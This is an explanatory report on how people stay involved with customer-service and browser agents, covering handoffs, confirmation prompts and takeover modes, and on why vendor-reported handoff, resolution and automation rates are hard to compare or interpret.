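# Human handoffs and confirmation prompts in customer-service, browser and computer-use agents

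## How people stay involved when an agent serves customers or uses a browser

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or clicking a button on a web page. A plain chatbot can only reply. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses nearly the same definition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* has a stricter one, which requires the system to run a whole workflow with a high degree of independence. Under that definition, a support bot that checks a claim and pays the refund is an agent, but one that only recites the refund policy isn't.

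Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, according to Anthropic. Two other kinds of agent deal with the general public. A customer-service agent talks to a company's customers by chat, email or phone and can act on their accounts. In a browser agent, the model receives screenshots of the browser and sends back clicks and keystrokes. A computer-use agent works the same way but can use other programs too.

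Customer-service and browser agents both rely on people at certain moments. This is usually called human in the loop, meaning that a person approves, supervises or can step into the agent's work. The term's scope varies. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on an early browser agent, uses it for all the safeguards that let the user oversee the agent's steps. Intercom's help article *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* uses it for one feature of the company's customer-service agent, Fin, in which Fin asks an employee a question and waits for the answer.

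### A refund

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her coat arrived torn and asks for a refund. The shop uses Fin, an AI agent, which finds the order and reads the returns policy. If the shop has connected Fin to the right systems, it can also complete the refund without an employee. A handoff, which vendors also call an escalation, transfers a conversation like this one from the AI agent to a human employee.

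Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, transfers a customer at once if she clearly asks for a person. If she only types "agent", repeats herself across three turns or becomes angry, Fin usually offers a transfer and waits for her reply. The shop can also write its own rules, such as sending every order above a certain value to staff. Intercom explains that when one of these rules matches, Fin doesn't answer the question. Klaviyo's software also checks the rules before its agent drafts a reply, according to *How to configure escalation rules*. OpenAI advises developers to have an agent hand the case to a person if it still can't understand the customer after several attempts.

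The shop can also leave the conversation with Fin and bring in an employee for a single decision. Fin's *Procedures* (2026) introduced a step at which Fin pauses, a finance manager approves the refund from the messaging program Slack, and Fin continues. This employee approval is not a handoff, because the manager never takes over the conversation. The customer has no part in the approval and may see only a message that someone is reviewing her request.

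Programmers also use "handoff" when one AI agent passes work to another. In OpenAI's guide, a triage agent hands a question about a purchase to an order-management agent, and no human takes part. A log of handoffs from a system like that may contain many transfers that no employee saw.

### A grocery order

The person a browser agent serves usually also supervises it. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), which announced the browser agent Operator, includes grocery shopping among its examples. The user asks for their usual items from an online grocer, and the agent opens the site in its own browser and asks the user to take over at the login page. In takeover mode, the user controlled the browser directly, for example to enter a password or card number, and Operator took no screenshots while they typed. The user could also take control at any other time, and Operator handed control back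 when it got stuck.

The user logs in and returns control, and the agent fills the basket. Just before it places the order, it asks for approval. A confirmation is a pause like this, in which the agent asks the user to approve a specific action before it takes effect. OpenAI wanted Operator to ask before any action that changes the state of the world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The kind of mistake it wanted to prevent soon happened. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported in February 2025 that Operator had spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

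If the shopping list is in the user's email, another safeguard called watch mode applies. In watch mode, the agent stops unless the user stays on the page and supervises. On email sites, Operator paused automatically when the user became inactive or navigated away, and the user could resume the task on returning.

OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now says that this product is also no longer available and points readers to ChatGPT Work, whose agent has a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent still asks for confirmation and lets users take over the browser, but passwords now go into a secure form that hides them from the model. Microsoft's Cowork agent also handles logins separately, asking for an address or a code in the chat but switching the user to the browser to log in.

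### Who stops the agent, whom it asks, and what happens if nobody answers

| | Who decides that the agent stops | Whom it turns to | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The customer, by asking; the company, by writing rules; the agent, after failure or signs of anger | An employee, sometimes after an offer to the customer | The customer waits or gets no further help |
| Confirmation | The developer, by listing risky kinds of action; the agent must then recognise them | The user | The action usually waits |
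| Takeover mode | The user at any time; the agent at a login or when stuck | The user | The task stays unfinished |
| Watch mode | The developer, by choosing sensitive sites | The user, who has only to be present | The agent pauses |

The last column doesn't show the largest differences between products. In Intercom's version of employee approval, the company using Fin sets a time limit and chooses what happens when it runs out. Fin can wait indefinitely, hand the conversation to staff, or send its latest draft and carry on. If a company chooses the last option, customers may receive answers that no human has checked, even though its process formally includes human approval. The refund step is stricter. According to Fin's instructions, if the time limit expires, the procedure ends and the conversation goes to staff.

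Browser agents also differ in when they wait for the user. The cloud browser can keep working after the user has closed the computer, but it pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. ChatGPT agent needed the user's approval to check out a shopping basket, but in some other cases it could ask for feedback and continue without a reply, according to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents.

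Customers can also ask for a person when none is available. If a company hasn't set up a way to reach its staff, Fin does not offer a transfer. According to Fin's help centre, when Fin declines to answer a medical, legal or financial question and no employee is online, the customer has no fallback.

### What a count of these events leaves out

Counts of handoffs and confirmations are an unreliable measure of human oversight, partly because handoffs happen for different reasons. The agent may have failed, company policy may have forbidden it to act, or the customer may have wanted to talk to a person. Fin's reporting tools distinguish 15 reasons for a handoff, including a customer's request, frustration, a matching rule and a tool error, but a single published percentage combines them all. Intercom notes that most customers accept an offer of a transfer even when Fin could have resolved the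 issue, so the percentage also depends on how a company words its instructions to Fin.

Confirmations have a different weakness in that the log doesn't show whether a user read the prompt or just clicked it away. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to human review "produces rubber-stamp approvals" and recommends pausing only where human judgment would change the outcome. If that is right, users may give each prompt more attention when a product shows fewer of them.

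A takeover request also doesn't show that a person took over. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the cloud browser asking the writer to take over while the interface was frozen, so he couldn't. In watch mode, a pause records that the user had stopped supervising, so counting pauses measures lapses in supervision, and a session with no pauses may be one the user watched from start to finish.

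Counts of handoffs and confirmations miss some human involvement. When an agent refuses a bank transfer, as Operator did, it leaves the whole job to the user without a handoff or a confirmation. Intercom offers no reporting on individual decisions in the standalone version of Fin's refund step, so the shop must keep its own record. Human involvement is hard to classify even with the full transcript. Anthropic points out that a transcript may contain a human's words when no human is steering, for example when the agent's job is to moderate a user's message. As a result, its automated classifier sometimes detected human involvement when there was none.

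### Rates, and why they fall

Event rates can usefully be measured per task or per action. OpenAI's system card for Operator defines tasks as the user's goals and actions as the steps towards them. For example, buying shoes is a task, and searching for them, going to the checkout and paying are actions.

Suppose a shop's agent handles 100 conversations in a week. Some customers bring two requests, so the conversations contain 150 tasks, and the agent takes 1,000 actions to complete them. It stops 30 times for a person to step in. The shop could accurately report 30 stops per 100 conversations, 20 per 100 tasks or 3 per 100 actions. If an update makes the agent check everything twice and the number of actions doubles, the rate per 100 actions drops to 1.5, even though the agent still stops 30 times and employees do as much work as before.

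Those who publish rates cannot always use the denominator they would like. Anthropic counts tool calls (single uses of a tool) in its business customers' traffic because it has no reliable way to join their separate requests into sessions. For its own coding agent, it can count by turn or by session. Fin's escalation rate covers only the conversations in which Fin took part. The resolution rate also leaves out conversations the AI never touched, while the automation rate includes them.

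If the rate falls while the base stays fixed, the agent may have improved, with fewer misunderstandings and dead ends, but a looser rule can also lower the rate. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes an "automatically approve" setting for its browser agent. When it is on, a separate automated check, rather than the user, reviews steps such as submitting a form or sending a message, though the agent still asks before a purchase. The user will therefore see fewer prompts from the same model on the same tasks. ChatGPT's cloud browser has a similar setting that changes website access from "always ask" to "always allow" but keeps the confirmations for important actions.

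Giving an agent easier work also lowers its handoff rate. Suppose the invented shop's agent handed 40 of every 100 refund conversations to staff, then took on an equal number of delivery questions and handed over 5 of every 100. Its overall rate would fall from 40% to 22.5%, even though refund customers would be just as likely to reach a person as before.

Human work can also shift to steps that the handoff count doesn't include. When staff usually just confirm something after a handoff, Intercom advises companies to switch those cases to employee approval. An employee still checks the draft, but Fin keeps the conversation, and Intercom reports it as escalated only if the employee takes it over. Finally, a company can reduce its handoffs by having no staff to take them.

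Loosening a restriction on an agent can also lead it to ask more of the user. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser could not sign in to websites, so a task that needed a login stopped there. That changed on 25 August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The agent now pauses at a login, asks the user to sign in and then continues, so the user gets more requests than before.

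Anthropic reports that human interventions per session with its coding agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among its own staff between August and December 2025, though experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did. To show that people are also becoming less involved when agents serve customers or use a browser, a company would have to track one kind of event, such as handoffs, over time and with the same denominator. It would also have to keep the rules and the mix of tasks constant, or at least disclose them.

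## What model providers' usage logs show

A business that uses a support agent sees only its own conversations, while the company that supplies the underlying model handles traffic from thousands of businesses. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Anthropic, analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. It also examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's own coding agent.

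### Human involvement in a million tool calls

The researchers had Claude classify each tool call because, for privacy reasons, they could not read the customers' traffic themselves. Claude read the call, the business's instructions to the model and the conversation so far, then judged whether a person was involved, what safeguards the agent had, and whether anyone could undo the action. Where possible, the researchers checked these classifications against internal data.

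By this method, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement that a person approve certain actions. Some of those agents may have had only restricted permissions, so a person didn't necessarily review their work. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of calls. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

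Human involvement was less common on more complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% of calls on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also suspects that more of the complex tasks come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, but it can't measure how experienced its public API users are.

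These estimates of human involvement are probably too high, because Claude's mistakes were mostly cases where it identified a human who wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as upper bounds. If that is right, at least a third of the calls on high-complexity tasks showed no sign of human involvement.

### Customer service and restaurant bookings

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent, so the 73% average is almost useless as an estimate for support agents. If customer service made up 3% of the calls, the overall figure would be only three percentage points higher if people took part in all of those calls than if they took part in none.

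Sampling by tool call also gives customer service less weight than sampling by task would. A coding agent might make 200 calls to fix a bug, while a support agent makes four to complete a refund. In that case one bug fix counts as much as 50 refunds. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents agents that make many calls in sequence.

Such mistakes could also easily occur in customer service, because every support conversation includes a person. A classifier could mistake a customer typing a complaint for someone supervising the agent, even if no employee is following the conversation.

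Claude rated each call in the study from 1 to 10 for autonomy, where a low score means that the agent follows explicit human instructions and a high score means that it operates independently. The study then averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Making restaurant reservations averaged between 3 and 4, and triaging customer-service requests averaged above 6.

The scores don't establish that people supervise bookings more closely than support work. A booking can score low because the user named the restaurant and the time, even if the agent then completes it without asking. An agent doing triage can decide independently where each request should go and still send every one to an employee. One group of calls scored 7.5 even though its whole purpose was to monitor email and alert staff to urgent messages. Anthropic uses the scores to compare actions and attaches little meaning to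 any single value.

Anthropic may also miss people who review the work later. If a manager approves a refund in Slack, for example, the approval may happen entirely in software run by the shop or its vendor. Anthropic's 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement that Claude could detect from the calls. The true amount of human review could be higher, and for customer service nobody outside the businesses can tell by how much. Anthropic also can't distinguish live use from tests, so some of the traffic may not be real work.

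Nor can Anthropic calculate what share of support conversations reached an employee, because it sees single calls and not whole sessions.

### The trend in coding

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users no longer approving each action and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell in the second half of 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Only this last result tracks usage over calendar time, since the others compare users with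 different amounts of experience. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some users may simply have changed a setting that never suited them.

When an agent's user base is growing fast, an average across all users can hide changes in how much freedom individuals give the agent. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and new users auto-approve less often than experienced ones, so the average could stay flat even while each person was auto-approving more often.

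OpenAI's more recent figures for its own agent, Codex, suggest that people are supervising it less step by step. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and that more than 10% of users ran at least three agents at the same time at some point each week. Someone running three agents can hardly watch each of them closely. But the paper's measures of intensive use, such as running time, task complexity and the number of simultaneous agents, cover how much work people delegate and not how often they approve or interrupt it.

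The coding results may not carry over to other domains. Anthropic points out that users can run code to see whether it works, which makes it easier to trust an agent and catch its mistakes. A customer who receives a wrong answer about a returns policy may have no way to notice.

The Anthropic study's data on customer service cover only late 2025 and early 2026, though Anthropic said it planned to extend the analysis over time. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company works on its usage data with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Independent checks of the study would be valuable because Anthropic sells Claude, chose the categories and used Claude to apply them.

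### How people use Perplexity's browser agent

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has published two studies of its own logs. The earlier one, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), analysed the use of Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. It counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email or calendar program. Searching the web for an answer didn't count.

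Productivity tasks made up 36% of agentic queries, learning 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The most common task was helping with course exercises, at 9%. Searching for products made up 6%, but buying something wasn't among the ten most common tasks. An agent rarely needs approval to read, search or summarise, so a low confirmation rate with this mix of tasks may only mean that most of the work was harmless. Riskier uses were still common. Email services accounted for 11% of agentic queries, and changes to account settings or profiles for about 4%.

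The study's main results cover who used the agent, how much and for what, but not how often it stopped for the user. Such stops may have been rare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Comet worked autonomously once a user had started it, whereas ChatGPT agent had to get approval for sensitive operations.

Yang and colleagues also warn against treating an agentic session as fully automated, because users may split up a job and delegate only parts of it. Someone who asks Comet to find three flights, picks one and then asks it to fill in the passenger form is closely involved in the booking, but a log of confirmation prompts would not show this. The sample consisted mainly of early adopters and excluded business accounts.

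### A confirmation rate from live use

Perplexity's second study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) by Yang, Zyskowski, Yonack and Ma, does include a confirmation rate. It compares Perplexity's search engine with Perplexity Computer, a general-purpose agent released in February 2026 that can browse, write code, create documents and act in other applications. The study uses a sample of 10,000 pairs of sessions from the three months after launch. In each pair, the same user had made almost identical requests to the two products, and Computer had used at least one tool to carry out work, such as clicking in a browser or writing a file.

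| What happened at least once in the session | Share of Computer sessions |
|---|---|
| The agent paused for the user, for any reason | 38% |
| It showed an approval prompt | 24.2% |
| It asked an open clarifying question | 16.9% |
| It requested structured input | 2.3% |
| It waited for a file upload | 0.7% |
| The user stopped the agent | 3.7% |

The shares for the four kinds of pause add up to more than 38%, so some sessions contained more than one kind. These figures are more reliable than Anthropic's estimates of human involvement, because Perplexity's software records a pause when the agent uses a particular tool, so no model had to guess whether a human was present. The rate of pauses per query is much lower, at 13%, because an average session contained 5.3 queries.

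The 24.2% is a live confirmation rate, but it covers much more than browsing. It combines approvals for purchases with approvals for other actions, such as sending a message. It also excludes Computer sessions that only retrieved information, which would probably have needed fewer approvals, so the rate across all sessions may well be lower. Since the figure pools three months of use, it can't show whether prompts were becoming rarer.

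Users stopped 3.4% of sessions in the search engine, almost the same share as in Computer, although the search engine worked for an average of 33 seconds per session and Computer for 26 minutes. The study interprets this as a sign that users largely trust the agent to finish. But many users may have started a long task and gone to do something else, in which case they wouldn't have pressed stop even if the task was going badly. The log doesn't show which users were still watching. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* notes that three of the four authors work for the company and that the study includes no competing product. These are reasons to be careful with the more flattering interpretation, though they don't undermine the counts.

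People also checked Computer's work after it had finished. In a subsample of 1,000 pairs of multi-turn sessions, about a quarter of the follow-up messages to Computer asked it to revise or verify something, nearly the same share as for the search engine. A count of approval prompts would not include these requests.

Computer paused for its users far more often than they stopped it. Claude Code also asks for clarification more often than its users interrupt it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users interrupt Claude only slightly more on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in about twice as often. Human involvement in both products therefore depends heavily on the agent recognising when to ask. Usage logs don't include prompts the agent should have shown but didn't, so laboratory tests measure confirmation recall, the share of actions needing confirmation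 where the agent asked for it.

Anthropic gave Claude Code a Plan Mode because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Plan Mode presents the whole plan for approval before work begins, and the user can still intervene later. If a browser agent adopted the same design, one approval could replace a dozen, and its confirmation rate per action would fall sharply.

### Takeovers and handoffs

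Perplexity's figures for Computer have no category for users taking control of the browser, so they provide no takeover rate. They also don't explain why users stopped the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) provides some evidence on the reasons, based on observations of people working with a web agent in a study. Participants stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong element, got stuck in a loop or violated a preference they had never stated, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo.

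A more capable agent should need rescuing less often, but it can't know which toothpaste a user prefers if the user hasn't said. The participants fell into four groups, labelled takeover, hands-on, hands-off and collaborative, so any average rate depends on who is using the agent.

Most of this evidence also comes from a few American companies. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, notes that usage research has concentrated on US-based platforms, with little on Chinese ones. Anthropic has called on other developers to publish evidence of how people use their agents. For customer service, even complete logs from every model provider might not be enough to calculate a handoff rate. The vendor or the company running the support desk knows whether a conversation reached an employee, but the model provider may receive only the messages before the handoff.

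## Customer-service handoff rates reported by vendors and companies

Vendors of customer-service agents mostly advertise resolution rates, the share of conversations that the AI finished. The vendors' definitions make it difficult to work out from these rates how often people take over.

Much of the available detail comes from Intercom. ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports that the company renamed itself Fin, after its agent, in May 2026. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, announced on 10 September that it had completed its purchase of Fin (Salesforce, 2026).

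### Three rates and a new definition

Intercom measures how much support work Fin does with the automation rate, which it calculates from two other rates:

automation rate = involvement rate × resolution rate

Fin's involvement rate is the share of all conversations it takes part in, and its resolution rate is the share of those that it resolves. The automation rate is the product of the two, so a company can raise it by sending Fin more conversations, even if Fin gets no better at answering them. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* reports that Lightspeed, a commerce software company, had AI involved in 99% of its conversations and reached resolution rates of up to 65%, which makes an automation rate of up to 64%. With AI involved in only half of its conversations, the same resolution rate would have produced an automation rate of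 just under a third.

In the summer of 2026, Intercom changed which conversations it counts as involving Fin. Fin's explanation of the change uses a hypothetical company with 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them, had a chance to answer in only 500 because of the company's escalation rules, and resolved 250.

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
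| Resolution rate | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% |

Intercom now labels the other 250 conversations "constrained" and leaves them out of the involvement and resolution rates. Escalation rules are one cause. A conversation is also constrained if an automated workflow starts before Fin can respond, if Fin reaches a usage limit, if the customer asks for a person before asking anything else, or if the customer says "Hi" and never asks a question.

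The change makes sense for a company that wants to improve its setup. Under the old definition, a resolution rate of 33% could mean that Fin answered badly or that it rarely got to answer, and those problems need different fixes. But the new rate is less useful for measuring human involvement. Subtracting the resolution rate from 100% to estimate human involvement gives 67% under the old definition and 50% under the new one for the same conversations. The new calculation also excludes some customers who clearly wanted a person.

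The new definition also lets a company raise its resolution rate by sending Fin fewer conversations. Suppose 100 of the 500 conversations were billing disputes, and Fin resolved only 10 of them. If the company sends all billing disputes straight to staff, Fin resolves 240 of the remaining 400 conversations, and its resolution rate rises from 50% to 60%. Its automation rate falls from 25% to 24%, because staff now handle the ten disputes Fin had resolved. Under the old definition, the resolution rate would also have fallen, from 33% to 32%. The automation rate is therefore safer than the resolution rate for comparisons over time.

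Intercom applied the new definition immediately to companies that joined on or after 25 June 2026 and scheduled the switch for existing customers for the first week of July. It can recalculate rates under the new definition only back to 1 October 2025. Existing custom reports still use the old definitions, so two reports from the same company may show different resolution rates for the same month.

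### When silence counts as a resolution

Intercom recognises two kinds of resolution, according to Sher's help article *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "OK thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help. For companies that use Fin with another vendor's help desk, the limit for an assumed resolution is 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer.

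A customer who stops replying may have solved the problem, given up or phoned instead. Sher confirms that when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, Intercom counts it as a resolution and charges for it. This is hard to reconcile with Fin's *AI Resolution Rate*, a guide for buyers, which claims that Fin counts only genuine, positive resolutions. The guide also advises buyers to ask vendors whether they count inactivity timeouts as resolutions, and Fin's own billing rules do count them.

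Intercom does not count a customer's silence as a resolution if Fin only returned a greeting or if its last message was a clarifying question. If a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the resolution, even in a later billing period. But this rule covers only the same conversation, so the original resolution apparently stands if the customer phones the company or starts a new conversation.

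Intercom still counts a conversation as resolved by Fin if an employee joins after Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help. On Intercom's own help desk, a conversation can count as resolved even after the customer has asked for a person, if the company has Fin collect information before the transfer and the customer stops replying at that point. On other help desks, a conversation with Fin counts as unresolved if the customer asked for a person. The same conversation could therefore be recorded differently by two companies that use different help desks.

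*Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a post on Intercom's community forum, describes one customer's manual check of Fin's results over four weeks. Intercom had marked 16 of 40 conversations involving Fin as resolved, a rate of 40%, but the customer judged that Fin hadn't solved 9 of those 16. The post gives the corrected rate as 12.5%, though 7 out of 40 is 17.5%. The check covers a single small company and relies on its employee's judgment, so it can't show how often Intercom's label is wrong in general. Intercom itself had misstated the rule at an event that month, announcing that an employee's reply after Fin's answer would cancel the resolution. Its staff corrected this in the thread, explaining that only a customer's request for more help does so.

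Intercom's reporting tools show companies separate rates for confirmed and assumed resolutions, but its published averages for Fin combine them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the average comes from customers who stopped replying.

Zendesk, which also sells customer-service software, adds a check by a language model. Its standard messaging agent earns an "automated resolution" after 72 hours of inactivity if the model confirms that the agent's response was relevant. Some further conditions apply. For instance, if the agent used a fixed answer flow to recommend help articles, the customer must have opened at least one. The waiting time depends on the product:

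| Agent | When the vendor decides | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Fin on another vendor's help desk | After 24 hours of silence | The customer didn't ask for more help |
| Zendesk's standard messaging agent | After 72 hours of inactivity | A model finds the response relevant |
| Zendesk's advanced messaging agent | 2 hours after the first message, unless the company sets a longer period of up to 72 hours | A model finds that the agent resolved the request |
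| Zendesk's advanced email agent | 72 hours after the first message | A model finds that the agent resolved the request |

A model that reads the conversation can catch an irrelevant answer, which a rule based only on silence can't. But it has only the text, so if the agent promised a refund that never arrived, the conversation would look fine. Two hours is also a short wait for support work, since a customer who writes in the late afternoon may not notice until the next morning that the problem remains. Under Zendesk's rule, though, a conversation with one of its advanced agents can't count as an automated resolution once it has gone to an employee.

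Fin's buyer's guide says the industry has no standard definition of "resolved" and estimates, without giving a source, that different definitions can change a reported rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. If the estimate is roughly right, a ten-point difference between two vendors' advertised rates could come from their definitions alone.

### Why one minus the resolution rate is not the handoff rate

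If Fin resolves 76% of its conversations, employees handle less than the other 24%, because some unresolved conversations never reach a person. Sher writes in *Fin AI Agent reporting* that a conversation can end as confirmed resolved, assumed resolved, escalated or abandoned, where "abandoned" means that the customer left before Fin could provide an answer. Others are still pending because the customer has not yet replied or has given negative feedback.

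The averages Intercom advertises for Fin, its AI agent, are resolution rates. They can't be used to calculate handoff rates, because some unresolved conversations are abandoned or still pending. For example, if Fin was involved in 500 conversations, it might resolve 250 and hand 150 to staff, while customers abandon 60 and 40 are still pending. The resolution rate would be 50% and the handoff rate 30%. Intercom gives each customer a separate escalation rate in its reports.

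The subtraction can also underestimate human work, because Fin resolves some conversations with an employee's approval. According to Dawn P's *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate*, if the employee approves the draft or gives Fin an answer to pass on, and Fin's reply resolves the conversation, Intercom counts it as Fin's resolution. Intercom counts the conversation the same way if the time limit runs out and Fin sends its original draft. The automation rate therefore doesn't distinguish an answer that an employee supplied from a draft that nobody looked at.

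In the example of 1,000 conversations, suppose the company switches 100 handoffs to approvals and Fin's replies resolve all of them. The automation rate rises from 25% to 35%. Employees probably save time, since approving a draft is quicker than writing a reply, but they still decide what the customer is told in all 100 conversations.

A count of approvals would help, but Fin provides reporting data on its human-in-the-loop steps only for emails, not chats. Companies can also connect their own internal AI agents to these steps, in which case Fin pauses for another AI agent instead of a person.

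The automation rate also leaves out some conversations that involved no employee. According to Dawn P, it excludes custom answers, the fixed replies that a company writes for particular questions. These replies can settle a question without an answer from Fin itself or from an employee.

### What vendors charge for

Until 2026 Intercom charged companies only when Fin resolved a conversation, so it earned nothing from a handoff. *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), by Intercom's chief technology officer Darragh Curran, announced a broader billing unit, the "outcome", which includes some handoffs. Curran argues that in transaction disputes and subscription changes, a company's policy may require an employee to confirm the result. Fin might gather the details, update several systems and hand over only the final decision, and under the old pricing Intercom did that work for free.

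Intercom now charges $0.99 for a resolution or a "Procedure handoff", in which Fin follows a company's multi-step instructions that end with a transfer. It charges at most once per conversation. Fin's sales work has separate prices, including $9.99 for finding a prospect who meets the company's criteria.

This reduces Intercom's financial interest in keeping conversations away from staff, but only where the company using Fin has planned the handoff. Intercom normally earns nothing if a customer asks for a person, but it earns $0.99 if the customer reads Fin's answer and gives up. Nothing in Intercom's documents suggests that it designs Fin to exploit this, and Sher recommends that companies write rules that hand over frustrated customers. Because the incentive remains, a buyer would want to know how hard it is to reach a person.

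The new pricing also makes handoffs harder to count. Suppose a shop wants an employee to decide every refund above $200. If it writes this rule into its refund Procedure, Intercom records a Procedure handoff and charges for it, but if it writes the rule into its general escalation settings, Intercom records an escalation and doesn't charge. The customer's experience may be the same either way. A company that moved such rules from its escalation settings into Procedures could see its billable outcomes rise while the same number of conversations reached staff.

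Intercom also reports an "outcome rate", which is the sum of resolutions and Procedure handoffs. It can rise because employees are receiving more conversations, so it is not an automation rate.

Salesforce introduced similar pricing for its own support agent, Agentforce Help Agent, in July 2026. Salesforce promises not to charge if the customer asks for a human or gives negative feedback. The announcement also mentions customers who leave unhappy, but it doesn't explain how Salesforce would recognise one who leaves without saying so.

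### Fin's average resolution rate since 2023

Fin has the longest series of published figures for any one product. Intercom's *Meet Fin 2*, a launch talk from about 18 months after Fin's beta release, covers the early years. Later figures come from Intercom's website, Curran's post and Fin's buyer's guide. Salesforce (2026) also used the guide's figure in its June announcement, *Salesforce Signs Definitive Agreement to Acquire Fin*.

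| When | Average resolution rate | Customers covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | 23% | Not stated | Intercom |
| Fin 2, about autumn 2024 | 51% | Intercom's entire customer base | Intercom |
| April 2025 | 54% | Intercom's customers using Fin | Intercom |
| March 2026 | 67% | More than 7,000 teams | Intercom |
| June 2026 | 76% | More than 8,000 customers | Fin |
| September 2026 | 76% | Not stated | Salesforce |

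Intercom initially advertised a higher resolution rate for Fin than these averages. In July 2023, a customer on Intercom's forum quoted a promise from Fin's marketing site to "Resolve 50% of your support questions instantly" (*What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?*, 2023). Intercom later reported that the first version resolved 23%.

Fin's average rose 13 points in the 11 months from April 2025 to March 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. That fits the guide's claim of about one point a month over two years. The average then rose faster, from 67% in March to 76% in June, or three points a month. At one point a month, it would have reached about 70%.

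Fin may have improved faster than before, perhaps because of Apex, Intercom's own customer-service model. Or the 76% may already have used the new definition of involvement. The figure appeared before Intercom began to introduce that definition on 25 June, but Intercom must have worked on the change before announcing it, and it can calculate the new rate for any period since October 2025.

The change would not need to affect many conversations to produce the jump. If *c* is the share of Fin's active conversations that were constrained, then

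new resolution rate = old resolution rate ÷ (1 − *c*)

To turn 70% into 76%, *c* would have to be about 8%. In Intercom's invented example it is a third.

Salesforce still gave 76% in September, two months after the new definition took effect. If the June figure had used the old definition and 8% of conversations were constrained, the switch alone would have raised it to about 83%. An unchanged 76% makes more sense if the new definition was already in use in June, though Salesforce may have repeated an old number in a press release. Fin's explanation of the new metrics doesn't mention the 76%, so the definition behind that figure remains unknown. Until Intercom clarifies this, the rise from 67% to 76% shouldn't count as evidence of faster improvement.

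Salesforce also changed what the 76% was a share of. In June it said AI agents resolved an average of 76% of "support volume", which would make it an automation rate, but in September it called the figure an average resolution rate. The September wording is almost certainly correct. In benchmarks that Fin updated on 20 May 2026, the ten best-performing customers in each of 15 industries averaged 78% on automation and 85% on resolution, and it would be odd if the average customer were only two points behind them on automation. If Fin was involved in three quarters of the average customer's conversations, a 76% resolution rate would mean that Fin resolved 57% of that customer's support volume.

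### Changing customers, changing questions

The average can rise without the typical company handing over fewer conversations, because the companies in the average change. Curran counted more than 7,000 teams in March 2026. In June, the buyer's guide cited more than 8,000 customers, while ITPro found a claim of more than 12,000 on Fin's website.

New customers probably pull Fin's average down. The guide puts typical resolution rates at 20–45% in the first two months and 60–75% after six to twelve months, as companies improve their help articles and connect more systems. If so, the average has risen despite them. Cancellations would push the average up, since companies with poor results are more likely to cancel. To separate these effects, Intercom would have to follow a fixed group of companies from the month they started.

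Intercom also doesn't explain how it weights the average. Suppose one retailer has 91,000 conversations and an 80% resolution rate, while nine small shops each have 1,000 conversations and a 30% rate. The average is 35% across companies but 75.5% across conversations. A few large customers could move a conversation-weighted average by several points in a month.

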